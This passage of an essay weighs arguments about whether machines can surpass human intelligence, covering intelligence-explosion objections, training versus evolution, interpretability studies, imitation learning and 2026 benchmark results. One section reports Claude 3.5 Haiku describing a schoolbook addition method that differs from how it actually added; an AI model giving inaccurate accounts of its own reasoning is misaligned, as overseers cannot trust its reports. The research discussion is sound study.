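Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for every learning system finding some patterns easier to learn than others. The no-free-lunch theorems have a similar gap. A defender could answer that evolution took a very long time to produce a brain that learns the right patterns easily, and that engineers may not find an equivalent quickly. That may be true, but the proof Guerzhoy criticizes doesn't establish it.

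### Rising difficulty

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they will then quickly improve themselves to become many times more intelligent than people.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent far more on research to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in its productivity. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers doesn't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

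He also says that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, and cites chess and Go ratings among his examples. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Elo scale used in chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds.

Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad answers that Chalmers supports this with a single example, the computer pioneer Alan Turing, from a time when most of the easy discoveries were still to be made. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, works out what happens if difficulty grows as the square of intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one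 that is about 40% better than itself, which could design one 19% better again, and so on. The total gain levels off at

$$2^{\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots} = 2$$

so the whole series of redesigns only doubles the first machine's intelligence.

That ceiling comes from giving each machine a single attempt at a redesign. Researchers usually keep working, and human scientists have made progress for centuries without becoming any more intelligent by nature. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as design effort divided by difficulty. If effort is proportional to intelligence *I*, and difficulty to its square, then

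$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{cI}{I^2} = \frac{c}{I}, \qquad I = \sqrt{1+2ct}$$

where *c* is a constant and intelligence starts at 1. Intelligence now grows without limit, but ever more slowly. A tenfold increase takes 33 times as long as a doubling.

The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, even though research productivity fell. Rising difficulty is therefore a good argument against an intelligence explosion but a poor one against the possibility of machines surpassing people.

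### Technologies that worked before their theory

*Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that nobody can create the necessary software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". This is false as a general rule about technology. Farmers in Mexico began turning a wild grass with a few hard seeds into maize about 9,000 years ago, long before Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866. The farmers only needed to know that good plants tend to have good offspring.

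Steam engines are a closer comparison, because people designed them. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned about half a percent of the energy in its coal into useful work. John Smeaton roughly doubled that by testing a model engine and varying one part at a time. James Watt then saved much more fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. In 1824, when steam engines had been pumping out mines for more than a century, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits their efficiency. Developers of neural networks likewise improve systems whose workings they can't explain.

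But trial and error doesn't always succeed. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. They had good tests for gold, but none of their attempts came any closer than the others, so they had nothing to build on. Newcomen's successors had an engine that already worked, and they could measure every small improvement by the coal it saved. Thompson's search for a circuit failed until he gave it a score that rewarded small improvements.

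Lack of theory did limit the engine builders. They couldn't tell how much better an engine could get until Carnot's work led to a formula for the highest possible efficiency,

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 19%. Nobody has a comparable formula for minds, which is why estimates of headroom vary so widely. The builders were also bad at predicting failure, and high-pressure boilers killed many people before engineers learned why they burst.

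People who want to improve minds without a theory of cognition also need a way to tell a better mind from a worse one. In chess they can let two programs play each other, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. It is much harder to judge which of two machines gives better advice on a city's water supply for the next forty years, especially if both have more expertise than the judges.

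## Building minds by search and training instead of by understanding

Neural networks are the clearest case of people improving something like a mind without a theory of how minds work. Their makers choose how to score a network's performance, and a computer then finds changes to the network that improve its score.

### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In a language model, the calculation takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the network, a computer takes a passage that somebody has written, hides what comes next and measures the error of the prediction, usually as

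$$L = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. Suppose the passage is "He filled the kettle and made a cup of". If the network gives "tea" a probability of 20%, the error is 1.61. At 50% it would be 0.69.

The computer then works out how much the error would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

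$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the step size. This method is called *gradient descent*. Finding the slopes for all the weights takes only about twice as much work as making the prediction, so the method is practical even for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights.

Training tends to find weights that reflect grammar and common facts, such as that people drink tea, because those weights give better predictions. Nobody enters the rules or facts by hand. The developers choose the training text, the layout of the calculation and the size of each adjustment to the weights, often by trying several options and keeping the best.

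In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. During a typical research project, computing power seems fixed, so programming in expert knowledge seems the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method with more computation wins. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, while many researchers had hoped to program in a grandmaster's understanding.

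Sutton describes a tendency that depends on having a score that takes little computing power to calculate. General methods also take ingenuity to invent. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and earlier designs used the same computing power much less effectively.

Trained networks make it hard to argue that people cannot improve on what they do not understand. Deutsch can still reply that these networks do not create explanations as people do, but that reply does not dispute that developers can build capable systems without a theory.

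Developers who train a model plan the search and then have to study what it found, so training also doesn't fit the optimists' picture of an engineer who plans a clean design while evolution tinkers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare themselves to biologists, because a simple training method, like natural selection, produces intricate mechanisms. They work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their methods gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

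### Gradient descent and natural selection

Both processes improve a design by small steps, but they differ in most other ways:

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | random mutation and the reshuffling of genes | a calculated slope for each weight |
| Measure of success | number of descendants | an error score that people choose |
| What survives each step | genes, plus whatever the young learn from others | all the weights |
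| Time per step | about 25 years in humans | typically seconds |

Neither evolution nor gradient descent has foresight. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current point and cannot aim for a better design far away. In practice, large networks seldom get badly stuck, probably because with billions of weights some direction nearly always leads to a lower error. The people training a network do have foresight and can abandon a run, enlarge the network or change the data, whereas a species cannot start again.

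A search without foresight can still produce a system that plans. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it had internal signals for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed these signals or inserted others, the ending changed. They found this planning in about half the poems they examined.

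Calculating the slope makes training much faster than trying random changes. A random change to a network with *n* weights typically changes the error by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a step of the same length straight down the slope, and half of all random changes increase it. With a billion weights, the fraction is about one thirty-thousandth. Natural selection partly makes up for this by testing many individuals at once.

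The result of training also depends on how success is measured. Unlike natural selection, developers can reward the ability they want and nothing else. But they often reward something else because it is easy to measure, such as predicting the next word, which is not the same as thinking well.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues mainly from how much learning evolution and AI training retain. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so natural selection can improve the species only by slightly shifting inborn traits. Like Henrich, Pope credits culture with the sudden growth in human abilities. AI training already retains what a model learns from one step to the next, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

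One objection is that many animals pass on some knowledge by teaching or imitation, so it is odd that evolution left such a large gain unused for so long. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raised another objection, that a system might cross a threshold of understanding after which everything it had read would suddenly become more useful. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists.

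Byrnes, the physicist who criticised Cannell's tile model, thinks that people pair the wrong things when they compare training with evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) matches the genome with the code that developers write, a person's lifetime of learning with training, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained network. The developers then take the place of evolution.

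The amounts of information fit his version better. Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds about 50 million bytes. The weights of the largest Llama 3 model, at two bytes each, take up 810 billion bytes, roughly 16,000 times as much. The genome is far too small to be the counterpart of a trained network, but it has ample room for a method of learning.

Byrnes also explains why people design learning methods but leave the contents to a search. Automatic search works best for things that are quick to test and very complicated. A program that recognises trucks, for example, runs in a fraction of a second but has to allow for every shape, colour and angle. A single test of a learning method, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the method rests on a few simple principles that people can work out. On this view, engineers still need to understand how learning works, but not how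 thought works.

The division is less clear in practice. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its weights stay fixed and nobody programmed it to learn this way. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 did something like this, but he doubted it was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. He expected general intelligence to come from a system that keeps changing itself as it works, as a person does during a conversation, and he thought people would have to invent its learning method.

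### Whether trained networks are kludges

Evolution's blind search may have left flaws in the brain, and training could leave similar flaws in networks. Addition is a good case for seeing how a trained network works inside. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one part of the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another part uses only the last digits, with the equivalent of a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

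Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached the answer, and it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

An odd method can still be a good one. The schoolbook method has to finish each column before starting the next, but a network that must answer after a fixed number of stages can save time by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. For two-digit numbers, this may be close to the best available method. It suits long numbers less well, because the estimate must still be within about 5 of the true sum, even when the sum is in the millions.

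Networks can do better on longer numbers. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained on a mix of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network used the copied parts for both tasks.

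Some of the arithmetic in ordinary language models also looks orderly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, or rising spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as turning a clock's hour hand forward three hours from four brings it to seven. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size. The helix and the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be two descriptions of a similar mechanism.

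Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its addition table in other contexts. The entry for 6 and 9 is active in a list of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in academic citations, where volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 must date from 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

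*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence of untidiness. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which should breed. Mutation changed the networks behind the pictures and gradually added parts to them. The second had an equivalent layout but started with random weights, and was trained by gradient descent until its picture looked identical.

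The evolved network created left-right symmetry early and reused it, so it needed only 24 distinct internal patterns. The trained network's internal patterns were a patchwork, with left and right halves that did not match until the final stage. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network only smeared the picture.

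Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large language models have the same fault. In all three attempts, GPT-3 gave the right total for three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have acquired one general way of counting, or have seen enough examples to cover both cases.

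Another network with the same layout as the trained skull network draws the same picture and adapts better. The trained network is therefore a kludge if it is meant to be changed later, but the two are equally good if they only need to draw the skull.

People chose the parents in Picbreeder, and people like symmetry, so the experiment does not show that natural selection makes tidier minds than gradient descent. They also had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked promising, such as an egg that had started to resemble a teapot. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same evolutionary method to try to reproduce existing Picbreeder images, and got more bloated networks than the originals. Aiming at a fixed result may therefore cause more of the mess than gradient descent does.

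A follow-up by Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggests that tidiness has practical value. Networks often lose old abilities when people train them on something new. One of their two test cases was a V-shaped graph, which a network can represent as

$$y = k\,\big(\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)\big)$$

so that the single number *k* sets the slope of both arms. Lehman and Stanley trained networks to make the right arm steeper and then to restore it, over and over, without ever showing them the left arm. A tidy network can move both arms together and bring both back, but an untidy one gradually ruins the arm it never sees. In this test and another with images, the tidy networks forgot substantially less. They lost their advantage when a change was too large to make in one go, and both tests were tiny by the standards of a language model.

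Larger models may become better organized internally without any deliberate effort to make them so. Lindsey and colleagues compared the internal signals that models produce when reading the same paragraph in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more signals in common between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that the larger model more often represents an idea once instead of once per language.

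### How a system can exceed its human examples

A language model learns to imitate text, so we might expect it to be at most as good as the best people who wrote that text. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small transformers to predict the next character in the written record of moves. The models never saw a board or a list of rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model from 300 games against a chess program.

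The models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about the 1500 level. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The improvement comes from averaging. If the model has learned from *k* players, the probability it gives to a move *y* in position *x* is roughly

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* describes how player *i* chooses. A program that picks moves with exactly these probabilities copies the blunders along with the good moves, and Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting it cannot beat the best of its teachers. But a user can lower a setting called the *temperature*, τ, which makes the program favour likely moves more strongly:

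$$P(y) = \frac{\bar f(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar f(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that players choose the best move 30% of the time and each of twenty worse moves 3.5% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the program also plays the best move 30% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 79% of the time, and at 0.25 more than 99%. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote, in which individual blunders cancel out.

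Most of the gain came from a few positions where an ordinary player might make a mistake that loses the game. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most players share. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500, which probably explains why the third model gained nothing. They say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

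Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways a model can outperform the people whose writing it learns from in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it and trained a model on what the experts wrote. Voting also worked here. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Voting fails when experts share a misconception about subjects outside their own, but a model can still do well if they write mostly about what they know, because the reliable answers then outnumber the others on each subject. A model can also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows which town a composer was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model may be able to name the composer's country of birth, which neither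 expert could.

Combining knowledge this way could be very useful in science, where nobody can read everything. But the answer was already implicit in what people had written.

Self-play can train a program without human examples. AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves at Go. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search then looked several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

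Developers now use a related method for language models. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in the successful ones. This works for mathematics problems with known answers and for code with tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without giving it any more human solutions to imitate.

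As another commenter on Pope's essay pointed out, the method works only if a system can recognise good work more easily than it can produce it. It also needs some successes to start from. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score, which is also why Thompson's first circuits failed to improve.

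Researchers still dispute whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way did better on a single attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds of attempts. AlphaGo Zero shows that practice can produce abilities far beyond those of the starting network, at least in a game with clear rules and unlimited opponents.

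### Machines against people in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% this September on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI system had solved before. These problems suit the training method described above because they have definite answers that a computer can check, but they don't test the ability to choose a problem worth solving.

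ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best system in March scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard software and 99.9% in software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, because every model gets the same help in its standard software. The higher figure better describes what OpenAI's whole system can do. Choosing between the two is like deciding whether a person's notebook counts as part of their intelligence.

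Machines have also outperformed experts at a task with no formal rules. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. Persuasion has a measurable result, though, and models can learn from the large amount of persuasive text people have written.

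Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases from July, and stronger models have appeared since, so they cannot show the limits of what agents can do. But they fit the expectation that machines improve fastest where a computer can score the work.

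Together, these results refute the claim that people must understand cognition before they can build machines that beat experts at demanding intellectual work. They support premise 4 for a growing list of abilities. General intelligence also requires coping with new problems that nobody has turned into a test, and the evidence that machines surpass people at this is much weaker.

### Long tasks and the amount of data

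A model that fails to correct its errors may still do well on short tests, but on a long task one uncorrected error can spoil days of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by the hours a skilled human would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tests can measure.

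Half the time is not good enough for most jobs. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents may fail at a roughly constant rate per hour of work. A model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours would then complete a task of *t* hours with probability

$$2^{-t/h}$$

With *h* at 16 hours, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A system that notices and repairs its own errors would do better. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human help.

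Machines also need far more data than people do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 times as many. LeCun has argued that this comparison is unfair because a four-year-old has taken in much more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. But children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot account for most of the difference in language learning. Evolution may account for more of it, since a child is born with a brain that learns some things easily.

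Part of the waste may come from how networks learn. A commenter on Pope's essay asked readers to imagine preparing a new experiment by reading random papers for a week, at exactly one second per word, unable to stop and think or reread a difficult passage. Most people would learn far more if they could choose what to read. Kumar and colleagues write that language models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas a child learning to count will ignore a calculus lesson. A model may then learn a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus because it has not yet developed a general one.

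The need for data hardly holds machines back at chess or programming, where they can practise without limit. It matters more for a rare disease with forty known patients, where a human specialist may still learn more from each case. But the brain's ability to learn from little data shows that much better learning methods are possible. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one participant expected an extremely sudden leap in ability if anyone trained a machine that learned as efficiently as a person but over a far longer lifetime. The participant doubted, however, that a method for training one would arrive all at once.
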